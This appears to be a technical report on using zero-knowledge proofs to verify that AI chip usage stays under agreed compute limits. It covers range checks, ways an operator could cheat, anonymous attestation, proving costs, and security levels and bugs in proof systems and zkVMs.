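Most proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so their arithmetic has no negative numbers. If the prime is 10,007, an operator that exceeded its limit by 20 would have a slack, T − S, of 9,987 instead of −20, and would appear to be well under the limit.

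A range check prevents this by making the prover write the slack with a fixed number of binary digits, b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. The circuit contains one equation for each digit and one for the whole number:

bⱼ × (bⱼ − 1) = 0

b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + … = T − S

The first equation has only two solutions, 0 and 1, so each digit must be binary. With seven digits, the largest slack is 127. The number 9,987 needs 14 digits, so the prover cannot satisfy both equations. Russinovich and colleagues note that some operations in a circuit need an equation for every bit, so they take more computation than operations that a circuit can express directly. Comparing two hidden numbers is one of these operations.

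Each chip's difference needs a range check too, because a counter that had fallen would also produce a negative number. Limiting the size of each difference also keeps the sum from exceeding the prime and wrapping around to zero. With a prime of 10,007, for example, a total of 10,057 would look like 50. The prime must therefore exceed the largest total the range checks allow, by enough that a negative slack cannot look like a small positive one.

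A limit of 10²⁵ takes 84 bits to write. Proof systems that use primes of about 250 bits can handle a number that size directly. But many faster systems use 31-bit primes, or about two billion, including some zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. They have to split each number into pieces, check the range of every piece and track the carries between pieces, as in column addition. Six 16-bit pieces give 96 bits, enough for totals up to 7.9 × 10²⁸. Petrie and Aarne chose the same size, 12 bytes, for each chip's operation count in their flexHEG hardware.

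The parties could avoid the splitting by counting in larger units. In units of 10¹⁸ operations, 10²⁵ becomes ten million, which takes 24 binary digits. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second adds 2,592 units in 30 days, so its difference fits into 12 digits. With 10,000 chips, the largest total those digits allow is about 41 million, well below two billion. With a million chips it is 4.1 billion, and a large total could again be mistaken for a small one. Rounding also introduces an error of up to one unit per chip, which across 10,000 chips is at most 10²² operations, or 0.1 per cent of the limit.

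### Four chips and a limit of 100

Suppose a registry contains four chips, each with a weight of 1, and the agreement allows them 100 busy hours in total over one week. The prime is 10,007.

| Chip | Opening reading | Closing reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 | 440 | 30 |
| B | 275 | 300 | 25 |
| C | 130 | 150 | 20 |
| D | 85 | 100 | 15 |
| Total | | | 90 |

The slack, T − S, is 100 − 90 = 10, or 0001010 in seven binary digits. The prover shows that each of the seven hidden digits is 0 or 1 and that together they encode T − S. A week has 168 hours, so each chip's difference fits into eight binary digits. The verifier learns that the total was at most 100, but not that it was 90 or that chip A was the busiest.

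Now suppose chip D ran for 45 hours, so its counter reads 130 and the real total is 120. The operator could try to hide the excess in several ways.

| What the operator submits for chip D | Apparent total | Slack | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reading, 130 | 120 | −20, which becomes 9,987 | Limit |
| Nothing | 75 | 25 | Coverage |
| Chip C's records again | 95 | 5 | Signatures, because chip C's key is not chip D's |
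| A signed reading of 60, after resetting the counter | 50 | 50 | No falling counters |
| Wednesday's signed record, with a reading of 100 | 90 | 10 | Signatures, because the freshness value is out of date |
| A signed reading of 90, after resetting the counter | 80 | 20 | None |

The proof cannot detect the last attempt, because the chip did sign a reading of 90, which is higher than its opening reading. Taking readings more often would not help, since an operator that could reset the counter at will could do so just before each reading. Only the hardware can prevent the reset. An operator that extracted chip D's signing key could get the same result without touching the counter.

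### When the readings in between matter

A period total needs only the first and last readings from each chip because the readings in between cancel out. If chip D's counter reads 85 on Monday, 92 on Wednesday and 100 on Sunday, then (92 − 85) + (100 − 92) equals 100 − 85.

A rolling limit also needs the readings in between. With daily readings for a year, the circuit first adds up the weighted readings of all the chips for each day. The work done in any 31-day stretch is the difference between two of these daily sums, so the limit takes 335 range checks, one for each stretch in the year. The circuit also has to check a signature for every chip on every day, which for a large fleet takes far more computation than the range checks.

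Enforcing a limit on each training run requires a reading whenever a chip switches runs. If chip A's counter read 410 hours at the start, 422 at the switch and 440 at the end, 12 hours belong to the first run and 18 to the second. Because these switches happen at irregular times, the coverage check can't determine how many records there should be, and the operator could leave some out. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could securely count the certificates they issue. If a chip also signed this count as part of each record, the circuit could check that no numbers were missing. For a chip whose closing record was number 58, the operator would have to include all 57 earlier records.

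In runs that use many chips, the same operations can be counted twice because the chips keep exchanging results. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only one running total, the second would report 3,000 and the first would add its own 2,000, for a count of 5,000 instead of 3,000.

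In their design, a secured network component on each chip, called the Interlock, keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that may have contributed. Each entry has a session number, which the Interlock generates when the chip is switched on, and an operation count that starts at zero. Data sent to another chip carries the whole log. The receiving Interlock adds any sessions it has not seen and, for the others, keeps the higher of the two counts. In the example, the first chip would find its own session in the returned log and arrive at 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, little compared with the gigabytes that chips already exchange.

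A signed copy of this log could leave the data centre with the finished model, but an outsider could then see how many chips took part and how much computation each one did. The operator could instead use the log as the private input to a threshold proof. The proof's circuit would check that the session numbers were in strictly increasing order, so that none appeared twice, and that the counts added up to no more than the limit. Petrie and Aarne's design does not include this proof.

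### Extending one proof hour by hour

If 10,000 chips each sign one record an hour, they produce 7.2 million records in 30 days. Some verifiers will want evidence before the end of the month, so the operator can use recursion and folding to extend a single proof as records arrive.

The operator keeps a short summary, called the state, containing the current hour, a commitment to every chip's latest reading, and the running total S. Each hour, the operator runs the same circuit on the old state and the new signed records. The circuit checks the signatures and coverage, confirms that no counter has fallen, adds the new work to S, and produces the next state.

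With recursion, the circuit also verifies the previous hour's proof, so the proof for hour 720 covers all the hours before it. With folding, the operator merges each hour's claim into one accumulated claim and proves only that claim at the end, which avoids verifying a complete proof at each step.

A random number can be used to merge two claims into one. For example, a prover claims to know a number x for which 5x = 15 and a number y for which 5y = 20. It commits to its answers, 3 and 4, before receiving a random number, say 7. The merged claim is that 5 × (3 + 7 × 4) equals 15 + 7 × 20, and both sides come to 155. If the second claim had been that 5 × 4 = 21, which is false, the right-hand side would have been 162. Two false claims could cancel each other out for only one value of the random number, and the chance of drawing that value from a very large range is negligible. Real circuits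 also multiply hidden numbers together, which leaves extra terms after a merge. Folding systems such as Nova keep a correction term to account for them.

The final proof stays small no matter how many hours it covers. Russinovich and colleagues report that Nova's compressed proofs for large circuits are about 9 kilobytes and take about 100 milliseconds to verify.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using recursion to enforce a limit on the number of operations in a single training run. The developer commits to the limit before training starts. The proof for each training step adds that step's operations to a running total and checks that the total is still below the limit, which takes one addition and one comparison. A developer who went over the limit could not produce a valid proof for the next step. The number of operations per step comes from the developer's private description of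 the training procedure, but the running total is public.

A public running total would show the verifier when the operator was busiest, so it is better to hide the hourly state behind a commitment and make only the final claim public. To enforce a rolling limit, the state must also include the totals for the previous 31 days. Each day the circuit compares the new total with the one from 31 days before, then discards the oldest.

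Frequent readings also help when chips break. If a chip fails on day 20 and the agreement counts missing time at the peak rate, the operator's total includes ten days at full speed for that chip instead of thirty. The operator can keep running its chips after the total passes T, but it can no longer extend the proof, and the verifier would notice at the next deadline.

### Hiding which chip signed

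When an operator makes one proof about its whole fleet, the signatures are private inputs, so the verifier doesn't see them. If each chip instead reported separately, for example to an outside service that adds up the readings of several operators, an ordinary signature would identify the chip, and the service could follow its activity from hour to hour.

Direct anonymous attestation is designed for this situation. An issuer certifies each chip's key once, and the chip can then prove that it signed a message with one of the certified keys without disclosing which one. Lehmann and Zacharakis note in *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* that TPM 2.0, a standard for security chips, includes comparable mechanisms. The security hardware in today's phones does not support them and can make only ordinary ECDSA signatures.

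Lehmann and Zacharakis get around this by leaving the hardware as it is. The hardware signs a random challenge from the verifier in the usual way, and the phone's software then proves that the signature is valid under a certified key that stays hidden. One of their three versions builds on zkAttest, an earlier method for the same task. The core of the proof is a single equation:

z × K = α × G + Q

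K, G and Q are points on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. G is a fixed public point, K comes from the signature, and Q is the hidden public key. The secret number z is calculated from the signature. The prover can safely reveal K because it uses each signature only once. Anyone can calculate α from K and a hash of the signed message, because the message is the verifier's own challenge. The smallest of these proofs are about 1.5 kilobytes and take under half a second to make.

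A usage record would be harder to handle this way because the signed message contains the reading, which has to stay secret. The verifier could not calculate α, so the circuit would have to compute the hash itself, which would take much more computation. The chip could avoid this by signing a commitment to its reading instead, so that the signed message could be public without revealing the reading.

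Signed commitments would also simplify a proof about a whole fleet, and some schemes for private electricity billing use them. The verifier could check every signature directly, outside the zero-knowledge proof. If the commitments have the form gᵛ × hʳ, dividing a chip's closing commitment by its opening one gives a commitment to the difference between the two readings, and multiplying the results for all the chips gives a commitment to S. The operator would then need to prove only the range checks. But the chips would need to compute commitments, which an ordinary signing circuit does not do.

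Anonymous reports also create a new way to cheat. Suppose the four chips in the example report separately and the service expects four readings. If chip C reports twice and chip D, which has 45 hours, does not report, the service still receives four valid readings that add up to 95 hours.

One-time tags prevent this. For each period, the verifier publishes a new number, and each chip raises it to the power of its secret key to produce a tag. In a toy version that keeps only remainders after division by 23, a chip with the secret 7 turns January's number, 3, into the tag 2, and February's number, 4, into the tag 8. The chip attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from the same secret as its certified key. If it reported twice in January, the tag 2 would appear twice and the service would reject the second report. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the secret could tell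 that the January and February tags came from the same chip. If the registry lists four chips, four different tags also show that every chip has reported.

Hardware limited to ECDSA cannot compute such tags. Lehmann and Zacharakis mention that Europe's planned digital identity wallet will at first rely on batches of single-use credentials instead. A chip registry could issue each chip one credential per reporting interval, so a second use would be obvious. But the issuer could keep a list of which chip received which credential, and the reports would no longer be anonymous if it shared that list with the service.

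### What a valid proof establishes

In the version with two readings per chip, a valid proof shows that the operator knows an opening and a closing record for every chip in the registry, and that these records match the commitments the operator published at the start and end of the period. It also shows that each record carries the freshness value for its date and a valid signature under the chip's registered key, that no chip's counter decreased between the two dates, and that the weighted differences add up to at most T. The verifier also knows the number of chips, because the registry lists them, and whether the operator met the deadlines. It does not learn the total, how far the total is below T, or how busy any chip was.

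*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a valid proof certifies the relation encoded in it. If engineers encode the wrong relation, a proof can be valid without proving what they intended. Without the range check on the slack, for example, the four chips would pass with a total of 120. Russinovich and colleagues stress that the verifier must review the code for the checks in advance because it cannot inspect the data afterwards. Lehmann and Zacharakis point out that subtle mistakes in circuits have repeatedly led to critical vulnerabilities in deployed systems.

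A trusted execution environment could run the same five checks, but Russinovich and colleagues warn that a hardware fault that flips a bit inside one could produce a signed false report. If the same fault occurs while the operator is computing a zero-knowledge proof, the proof fails to verify.

A verifier could also check a sample of the records instead of demanding a proof about all of them. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the verifier receives only signed hashes of the operator's evidence. It can later demand a random selection, which the operator loads into a secure environment that discloses only an agreed result. Zero-knowledge proofs would be used instead if they became practical. Sampling is likely to catch widespread cheating but can easily miss a few false records. If 100 out of 10,000 records would fail a check, a random sample of 100 has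 about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one record would fail, the chance is 1 per cent.

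## What it costs to prove continuous usage logs, and how mature the tools are

Nearly all the computation in a proof about signed chip records goes to checking signatures and hashes, rather than adding up the readings. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how many signed records the proof covers. Based on current timings, proving even hourly records from a large fleet would take only a few processors, but the software that makes the proofs still has serious bugs.

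### Where the computation goes

A proof system turns each check into equations, and the prover's work grows roughly with their number. Adding a reading to the total adds almost no work. Proving that a 12-digit binary difference isn't negative takes 13 equations. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) uses 29,725 equations in a common format to prove the SHA-256 hash of a single 64-byte block, about 2,300 times as many as the difference check.

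SHA-256 takes so much computation to prove because it scrambles individual bits, while most proof systems calculate with large numbers and have to treat every bit as a separate hidden value. ECDSA, the signature scheme in most security chips, is hard to prove for a different reason. It calculates with remainders after division by one particular 256-bit prime, and most proof systems need a different prime to run quickly. Frigo and shelat estimate that imitating one kind of arithmetic inside the other takes 40 to 100 times as many operations.

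The same overheads appear when a zkVM runs the checks. In *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, Oshitani timed Ethereum operations inside two zkVMs, SP1 and RISC Zero, on four high-end graphics cards. Cryptographic operations were generally among the slowest to prove relative to the amount of work Ethereum charges for. SHA-256 was about ten times faster in RISC Zero than in SP1, but Keccak, another hash function, was about twelve times slower. Oshitani thinks this is probably because each system has special circuits that the other lacks. An operator that chose its zkVM without checking which hash its chips used could need about ten times more proving time than necessary.

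### How the proof families compare

Proof systems trade the prover's time against the size of the proof and the assumptions behind it. The proof sizes below for Groth16 and RISC Zero come from *Benchmarks Report* (2026), which tested 15 systems on the same computer. Nova's comes from Russinovich and colleagues, and Longfellow's comes from a paper by its designers, Frigo and shelat.

| Family | Example | Prover | Proof size | Secret setup | Resists quantum computers |
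|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | Groth16 | Heavy elliptic-curve arithmetic | About 1 KB | Yes | No |
| Folding | Nova | Suited to one step repeated many times | About 9 KB when compressed | No | No |
| Hash-based | RISC Zero, Winterfell | Often fast, but can need gigabytes of memory | 218 KB for RISC Zero | No | Yes |
| Sumcheck with Ligero | Longfellow | Fast for small statements | 291 KB for a small credential | No | Yes |

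A secret setup produces public parameters from random numbers that everyone must destroy afterward, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Frigo and shelat rejected proof systems that need one for identity documents, because every issuing authority would have to take part in the setup. This would be easier for two states with a bilateral agreement. Each could contribute its own random numbers, and forging a proof would require both sets, so a state that destroyed its own would be safe from forged proofs.

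A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which would let an operator forge pairing-based proofs. Hash-based proof systems avoid that risk, but if the chips still signed their records with ECDSA, which also uses elliptic curves, the operator could forge the records and then make a valid proof about them.

### Longfellow

Longfellow, which Frigo and shelat developed at Google, is the closest system in use to a proof over chip-signed readings. It proves facts about data signed with ordinary ECDSA keys, mainly for digital identity documents. A state signs a driving licence that contains the public key of the holder's phone. When a website asks for proof of age, secure hardware in the phone signs a fresh message. The phone then proves that both signatures are valid, that the licence has not expired and that the holder is over 18, without revealing the rest of the licence.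 A metering proof would need similar parts, but a chip registry would replace the state, a chip would replace the phone and a usage limit would replace the age limit.

Many provers spend most of their time committing to every intermediate value in a calculation. Longfellow commits only to the hidden inputs, 1,085 numbers for one ECDSA signature, and uses a protocol called sumcheck to show that the other values follow from them.

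Sumcheck lets a prover convince a verifier of a formula's total over many inputs, while the verifier evaluates the formula only once. Take g(x, y) = 1 + x + 2xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values, 1, 2, 1 and 4, add up to 8. The prover first sums over y only and sends the result, 2 + 4x. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the total, 2 + 6 = 8, then picks a random number for x, say 5, where the expression equals 22. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 6 + 10y. The verifier checks that 6 + 16 = 22, then picks a random number for y, say 3, and gets 36. It then computes g(5, 3) itself and checks that the result is also 36.

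A prover that claimed a total of 9 would have to send a false expression in the first round, such as 2 + 5x. At 5 this gives 27 instead of 22, so the prover would have to send another false expression in the second round, and the final check would expose it. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false expression gives the right value only if the verifier happens to pick that point. With 20 variables the total covers about a million values, but the protocol takes only 20 rounds.

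Longfellow writes the signature check as layers of sums and products and applies sumcheck to each layer, working back from the result to the inputs. The prover's messages could reveal something about the hidden data, so the prover sends commitments to the messages instead. It then uses an older proof system, Ligero, to show that the hidden messages would have passed the verifier's checks. Ligero arranges the hidden numbers in a grid and extends each row with an error-correcting code, so that rows that differ at all end up differing in most places. The prover commits to the columns with a Merkle tree, and the verifier inspects 128 randomly chosen columns.

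Longfellow also uses two kinds of arithmetic. It checks signatures with the prime that ECDSA already uses, and it checks hashes with binary arithmetic, which handles single bits easily. To stop a prover from using different data in the two parts, each part computes a short authentication code on the values they share. Mohnblatt explains in *Highlights of libZK, the Google Wallet ZKP* that the prover and verifier have to choose the key for this code together. A prover that knew the key in advance could fake a match, and a verifier that knew it could learn something about the hidden values.

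Frigo and shelat measured 58.8 milliseconds to prove one ECDSA signature, 87.0 for two and 110 for three, using a single thread on an Intel server processor. Verifying one took about 6 milliseconds. The proof for a complete mobile licence took 1.15 seconds on the server and 1.17 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro phone, mostly because the proof has to cover the hash of a document of up to 2,231 bytes. Earlier systems needed a minute or more for comparable credentials.

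The 60-millisecond figure slightly understates how long a metering proof would take, because the verifier in that test already knew the public key and the hash of the signed message. A usage proof would hide both, so the prover would also have to prove the hash. A closer comparison is Frigo and shelat's 183-byte test credential, which has two signatures, one hash and two date checks. It took 332 milliseconds to prove using a single kind of arithmetic.

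Google has since built Longfellow into Google Wallet for age checks. In *libZK*, Geoghegan, Frigo and shelat (2025) reported that better algorithms had made Longfellow more than 20 per cent faster, and that proving one signature took 16.7 milliseconds on an Apple M4. They also reported that two outside security reviews raised no problems with the proof scheme. Longfellow is planned as an experimental feature in the European Union's age-verification specification.

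ISRG, a non-profit that works on internet security, has written a second implementation in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. According to ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, a European identity wallet called wwWallet plans to use it. Geoghegan and colleagues present the work as a way to find problems in the specification, and by November 2025 it had turned up 42 issues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a draft of the system, but the system's developers were still discussing which IETF group should take it on.

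Longfellow proves one person's credential at a time and has not been used to add up readings from thousands of chips. Its designers reduced the prover's work rather than the verifier's, because the prover is usually a phone. For a large fleet, the operator would have to add another layer to compress the proofs.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

*Benchmarks Report* ran its tests on an Apple M1 with eight cores and 16 GB of memory. Miden, a zkVM with special support for elliptic curves, proved one ECDSA signature in 0.346 seconds. Barretenberg took 1.14 seconds and ProveKit took 2.35 seconds. All three were slower than Longfellow's published figures, but those figures came from different hardware, and the report did not test Longfellow.

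Binius, which uses binary arithmetic, proved the SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes in 103 milliseconds on the M1. On phones, the same task took about five seconds. Expander took 543 milliseconds for the same 2,048 bytes but needed 7 GB of memory, while Ligetron needed only 140 MB but was about 50 times slower than Binius.

For metering, the report's privacy findings matter more than its timings. Seven of the 15 systems were not zero-knowledge, so they could prove that a total was correct but would not reliably hide the readings. Six offered only 96 to 100 bits of security, below the usual target of 128. Only ProveKit and Ligetron combined zero knowledge, 128-bit security and resistance to quantum computers.

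Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, checked that every system they compared was proving the same public claim, because published benchmarks often compare different tasks. No family of systems was best on every measure. With eight processor cores, Plonky3 and Winterfell, both hash-based, used the least time and memory across the tests. Groth16 produced proofs of less than a kilobyte. The zkVMs needed more memory and made larger proofs. Putting a zkVM's result inside a Groth16 proof reduced the final proof to the size of other Groth16 proofs, but proving then took a lot of computation.

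*SoK* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a zkVM into three layers: the instructions a program can use, the machinery that records its execution, and the proof system underneath. Projects make different choices in each layer, which explains some of the variation among zkVMs, so a single speed figure for all of them means little.

### The cost for 100,000 chips over 90 days

No published assessment covers a fleet this large. The figures here are order-of-magnitude arithmetic that multiplies the number of signatures by published proving times.

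If each chip signs one reading at the start of the period and one at the end, the proof covers 200,000 signatures. At 60 milliseconds each, one processor core could prove them in about 3.3 hours. Hourly readings would produce 216 million signatures, which would take 3,600 core-hours to prove. Fewer than two cores running continuously over the 90 days could do this for all 100,000 AI chips.

Hashing roughly doubles the proving time. Suppose each record needs three hashes, one for the message the chip signed, one for the commitment that hides it and one for a joining step in the Merkle tree, and each hash covers two 64-byte blocks. Frigo and shelat's timings imply about 9 milliseconds per block in longer messages, so the hashes would add 54 milliseconds per record. The hourly version would then take about 6,800 core-hours, or a little over three cores working continuously.

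General-purpose systems would need more computing power. At their speeds on the M1, keeping up with the hourly signatures would take ten such computers with Miden, 32 with Barretenberg or 66 with ProveKit. Even 66 desktop-class machines are few compared with a data centre of 100,000 AI chips, so proving time alone is a weak reason to reject hourly reporting.

Combining the proofs is harder. If every hourly record had its own 291 KB proof, the verifier would receive about 63 TB for the quarter, and the separate proofs wouldn't establish the total. The operator would have to put many records into each proof. For one hour's 100,000 signatures, the hidden inputs alone would take about 3.5 GB, or 14 GB after Ligero's encoding, which a server can hold in memory. The encoded inputs for a whole quarter would take about 30 TB, so the operator would have to prove each hour separately and link the proofs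 by recursion. Frigo and shelat's timings stop at three signatures and don't include the linking.

The operator can reduce the signature cost in several ways.

| Arrangement | Signatures in the proof | Core-hours for signatures |
|---|---|---|
| First and last readings only | 200,000 | 3.3 |
| Hourly readings, each proved separately | 216 million | 3,600 |
| Hourly readings, proved in batches | 216 million | About 1,500 |
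| Hourly readings, proof-friendly signatures | 216 million | About 600 |
| Hourly readings, each chip signs once a day | 9 million | 150 |
| Hourly readings, one signature per rack of 100 chips | 2.16 million | 36 |

Batching saves time because some of the work in a proof is done only once, however many signatures the proof covers. In Frigo and shelat's tests, each signature after the first added about 26 milliseconds instead of 59. The estimate of 1,500 hours assumes that this saving continues far beyond the three signatures they tested.

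A proof-friendly signature scheme uses arithmetic that suits the proof system. Frigo and shelat timed BBS+, a scheme designed for anonymous credentials, at 10.2 milliseconds, about a sixth of their ECDSA time. ISRG notes that standards bodies such as America's NIST and Germany's BSI have not approved the algorithms that suit zero-knowledge proofs best. Replacing the hardware in phones would also take years, but AI chips need new hardware anyway before anyone can trust their counters, and designers could add a new signature scheme at the same time. However, BBS+ relies on elliptic curves, and Geoghegan and colleagues say that Apple, Google and European officials would rather avoid new elliptic-curve schemes because of quantum computers.

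The chip determines how it hashes the message it signs, but the operator and verifier can choose the hash for the Merkle tree without changing the chip. With Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, Expander took 3.9 milliseconds for 16 numbers in *Benchmarks Report*. Poseidon is much newer than SHA-256, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses.

If a chip signs once a day, it can keep a Merkle tree of its 24 hourly readings and sign only the root. The verifier trusts the same chip as before, and the computation for signatures falls by a factor of 24. Proving the hourly readings would still require hashes, which would take about 2,200 core-hours with SHA-256. The evidence would also arrive daily instead of hourly.

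Collecting readings for a whole rack saves the most compute, but it adds a new device for the verifier to trust. The device would check the signatures of 100 chips and sign only the total of their readings. An operator that took control of it could hide the work of 100 chips with one false signature instead of tampering with 100 counters. The verifier would also have to check which chips were connected to the device, because the proof would no longer cover each chip separately. To limit this risk, the operator could commit to the chips' own signed records and let the verifier inspect random racks. But if only the first and last readings are used, proving each chip separately already takes so little compute that there is no reason to accept the risk.

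### How hard a proof is to forge

Cryptographers measure security in bits. At 100 bits, an attacker needs about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to forge a proof, and each bit lost halves the work. A system that turned out to have 80 bits instead of 100 would be about a million times easier to attack.

Losses of this size have become a practical concern. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds development of the Ethereum blockchain, wants zkVMs to prove that each new block of transactions is correct, so that other computers can check a short proof instead of redoing the work. The tools became fast enough during 2025. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds. But many of these systems rely on mathematical conjectures for their advertised security, and researchers had recently disproved some. Kadianakis warns that an advertised 100 bits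 of security might really be 80.

This matters especially for metering, because the possible attacker owns many AI chips. If each forgery attempt took 1,000 operations, an operator with 100,000 chips that each did 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 140 days to break an 80-bit system and about 400,000 years to break a 100-bit one. The figure of 1,000 operations is only a guess, but the estimate shows that 80 bits would be too few.

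Frigo and shelat chose settings that give Longfellow about 86 bits of statistical security, partly to keep the proof small enough for Android's channel for passing data between apps. Under the same assumptions, the operator would need about 25 years. A metering system has no such size limit and could open more columns of the Ligero grid. If security grows in proportion, opening about 190 columns instead of 128 would give 128 bits.

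The verifier could also choose the random challenges itself during a live exchange. A cheating operator would then have one attempt, with about a 1 in 2⁸⁶ chance of success, instead of testing as many forgeries as it liked in private. Mohnblatt notes that Longfellow has a security proof for this live version that does not depend on an idealised model of hash functions. A live proof convinces only the verifier who chose the challenges, so each party to an agreement would have to run its own exchange. That is impractical for a public blockchain but manageable for a regulator or a few treaty partners.

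Kadianakis set three deadlines for Ethereum's zkVM teams. By the end of February 2026, they had to enter their designs in *soundcalc*, Ethereum's shared security calculator. By the end of May, they had to reach 100 bits of provable security with proofs of at most 600 kilobytes, and by the end of 2026, 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes. Provable security doesn't depend on the disputed conjectures. The smaller size limit makes the last target harder, because more security usually means larger proofs.

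In February, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved the final deadline forward to early December and asked each team to describe its whole design in a single document. Teams deliver the document in three stages, and the last must include a proof sketch that the system is sound. A zkVM splits a long program into segments, checks its memory and merges the partial proofs, and each part can be sound even if the connections between them are not. They also extended the calculator to cover lookups, which many systems use for range checks like those in a usage proof.

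*L1-zkEVM breakout #06, July 8, 2026* (2026), a summary of a call about the project, describes continuing work on testing and formal verification but gives no result for the May target. Cantina's *OpenVM v1.5.0*, a review of another zkVM, found that settings meant to provide 100 bits of provable security fell slightly short. The reviewers rated the problem low risk, and the developers fixed it.

### Bugs in circuits and zkVMs

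Security levels describe the mathematics of a proof system, but a programming mistake can let someone forge a proof with no real effort. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports on soundness bugs, which let a dishonest prover get a false statement accepted, and completeness bugs, which stop an honest prover from proving a true one.

Researchers found a serious soundness bug in RISC Zero in 2025. A dishonest prover could forge what the program read from memory, and the verifier would accept the proof. In a usage proof, an operator could have checked a genuine signed reading of 130 hours and then added only 60 hours to the total. In 2026, zkSecurity's AI auditing tool found another such bug in OpenVM. It would have let a prover fake the result of a pairing check, a calculation that some signature schemes need. Both projects have fixed their bugs.

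A public audit contest for SP1 found seven medium-severity problems, according to Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026). In one, some verifiers accepted proofs that relied on an untrusted set of keys for the recursion step. An operator would depend on that step to extend one proof hour by hour. Gunton's *Update on Project 7* (2026) also reported many bugs and failures to follow the processor standard in three zkVMs.

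Completeness bugs, which make valid computations impossible to prove, are less dangerous for a blockchain's money but a problem for a compliance agreement. zkSecurity found seven completeness and correctness bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM by running the same programs on several systems and comparing the results. In one case, a valid program could not be proved because it wrote a result to a register that always holds zero. An honest operator whose usage program triggered such a bug would miss its deadline and look the same as one that had exceeded the limit. An agreement would need a fallback, such as a second proof system that both sides had approved.

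Writing a dedicated circuit avoids the complexity of a zkVM, but the developer can still leave out a necessary equation. zkSecurity tested its own AI auditing tool on a public collection of known bugs in circuits written in Circom, a common circuit language. The firm reports that the tool found up to 66 of 70 bugs when directed to the faulty circuits, but only 40 of 56 when it had to search entire codebases.

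Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs by proving mathematically that the equations match a specification. Succinct, the company behind SP1, and the research firm Nethermind proved that if the equations for each of SP1's core instructions hold, then the machine carried out the instruction correctly. They did not prove completeness, which means that every valid program run can be proved, and a bug in a jump instruction later made some valid programs impossible to prove. According to an Ethereum Foundation analysis, one of the proof's stated assumptions is that SP1's optional memory protection is turned off. When it is on, an equation that forces the machine to check each instruction against the program no longer applies.

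An audit covers a particular version of the software, and any later change to the code would need its own review. In zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (June 2026), two consultants spent four weeks on the proof system and its verifiers in the first of four phases. a16z crypto, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, predicted in *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* that no zkVM would fully meet the first of the security stages the article defines for at least two years, or the last for at least four.

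For usage records, a dedicated circuit may be easier to trust than a zkVM. The list of checks is short and would rarely change, so reviewers could focus on one design. Geoghegan and colleagues count about 1,100 lines of code for Longfellow's Ligero component and roughly as many for its sumcheck component, compared with about 11,300 for a library implementing one elliptic curve used in pairing-based systems. The part that adds up readings across a fleet would be new and would need the same scrutiny.

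Because the proofs take little compute, an operator could also prove the same statement in two unrelated systems, such as a dedicated circuit and a zkVM. A dishonest operator would then need a soundness bug in both to prove a false statement. This would not help if both versions followed the same faulty specification, such as one that omitted the check that every chip in the registry had reported.

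## Proving the training computation itself

Every proof described so far relies on the counter inside each chip. A developer could instead prove that it carried out a declared training run and count the run's operations inside the proof. The operator would then gain nothing by resetting a counter, but the proof would have to cover the training computation, which is far larger than a list of signed readings.

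Training repeats the same kind of step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions about a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how much each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) contributed to the errors. The developer's software then adjusts the weights slightly. A complete proof would show that every step followed correctly from the one before.

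### What existing systems can prove

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, collects published performance figures and warns that differences in hardware and security settings make them hard to compare. The zkLLM system takes just under 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). VeriLoRA proves a complete training step, including the backward pass, but only for a type of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the large model fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step. A newer system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the steps into one proof for a whole run.

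If full training had VeriLoRA's overhead, a developer would need ten million chips for 90 days to prove every step of a run that used 10,000 chips for 90 days. Proofs of full training exist only for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one proof system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training lasted. Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, but it doesn't cover the training process, so models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations could produce equally valid proofs.

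### Why proving takes so long

AI chips are fast because they multiply huge quantities of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proof systems work with remainders of up to 256 bits, and one 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller ones. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, until very recently provers that run on GPUs did not use the parts of the chip built for AI.

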